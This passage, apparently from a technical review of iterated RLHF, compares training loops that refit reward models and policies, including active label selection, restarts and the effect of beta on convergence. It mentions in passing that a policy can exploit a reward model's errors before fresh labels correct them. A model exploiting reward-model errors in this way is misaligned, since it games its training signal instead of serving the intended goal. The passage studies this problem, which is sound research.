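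Asghari and colleagues report the opposite pattern for a loop that collects fresh labels. In one of their methods, a 9-billion-parameter policy gathers 25,600 comparisons, and then the reward model and the policy both restart and train again on all the labels so far. They say the advantage over a single round grows with more frequent restarts, though training new models so often eventually takes too much compute. The two findings are compatible because an update without new labels adds no information, which leaves little reason to update often, whereas fresh labels can correct the reward model's errors before the policy has exploited them for long.

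Fresh labels are also more useful if the overseer chooses the comparisons well. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that online RLHF usually relies on the policy's own randomness to vary the responses that labellers see, and that this randomness fades as the policy concentrates on a few responses. Asghari and colleagues' best method instead selects comparisons for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain, and updates the reward model and the policy continually. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a single round of training on 200,000.

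The theory also predicts that refitting converges when β is large enough, but these experiments hardly test this. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence theorem for performative prediction needn't apply to their loop, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. At their β of 0.0001, changing every score by just 0.0002 would be enough that Nair's bound no longer limits how much the policy's probabilities can change.

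Even so, their best configuration improved from round to round without large swings. One likely reason is the limit on training steps, which kept the policy far from its exact best response. Pooling the labels also reduced each new batch's influence, and restarting the policy prevented its changes from building up. Kang likewise assumes that the overseer keeps all earlier labels and measures every update from the original reference policy. But Kang's bound on the total loss also requires the true reward model to be among the candidates, which is unlikely when a 70-million-parameter network imitates a gold model a hundred times its size.

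Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for their own method, and Wolf and colleagues used the same value throughout. A useful next experiment would repeat the loop at several values of β, without pooling, and measure how much the reward model changes between rounds.
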